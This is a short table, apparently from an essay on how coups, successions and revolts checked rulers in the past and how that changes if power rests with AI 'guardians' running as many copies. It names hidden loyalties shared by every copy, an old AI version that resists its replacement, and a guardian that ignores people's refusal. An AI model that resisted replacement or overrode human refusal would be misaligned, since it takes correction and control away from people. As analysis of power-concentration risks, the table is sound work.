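| Coup | Insiders who could withdraw their obedience, plot in private and expect to succeed | Verified goals in every copy, and no small group able to change them | A hidden loyalty, exclusive access, or a flaw that every copy shares |
| Succession | A ruler who was dying or vulnerable, with no agreed heir or an impatient one | No upgrades, or upgrades that a competent and independent judge checks against the original goals | A new version that nobody can judge, an old one that resists, or copies that disagree about which is in charge |
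| Revolt | A government that depended on its people's work, taxes or military service | Automated work and policing under a guardian that ignores refusal | A guardian that reliably yields to refusal, or human control of something it needs |
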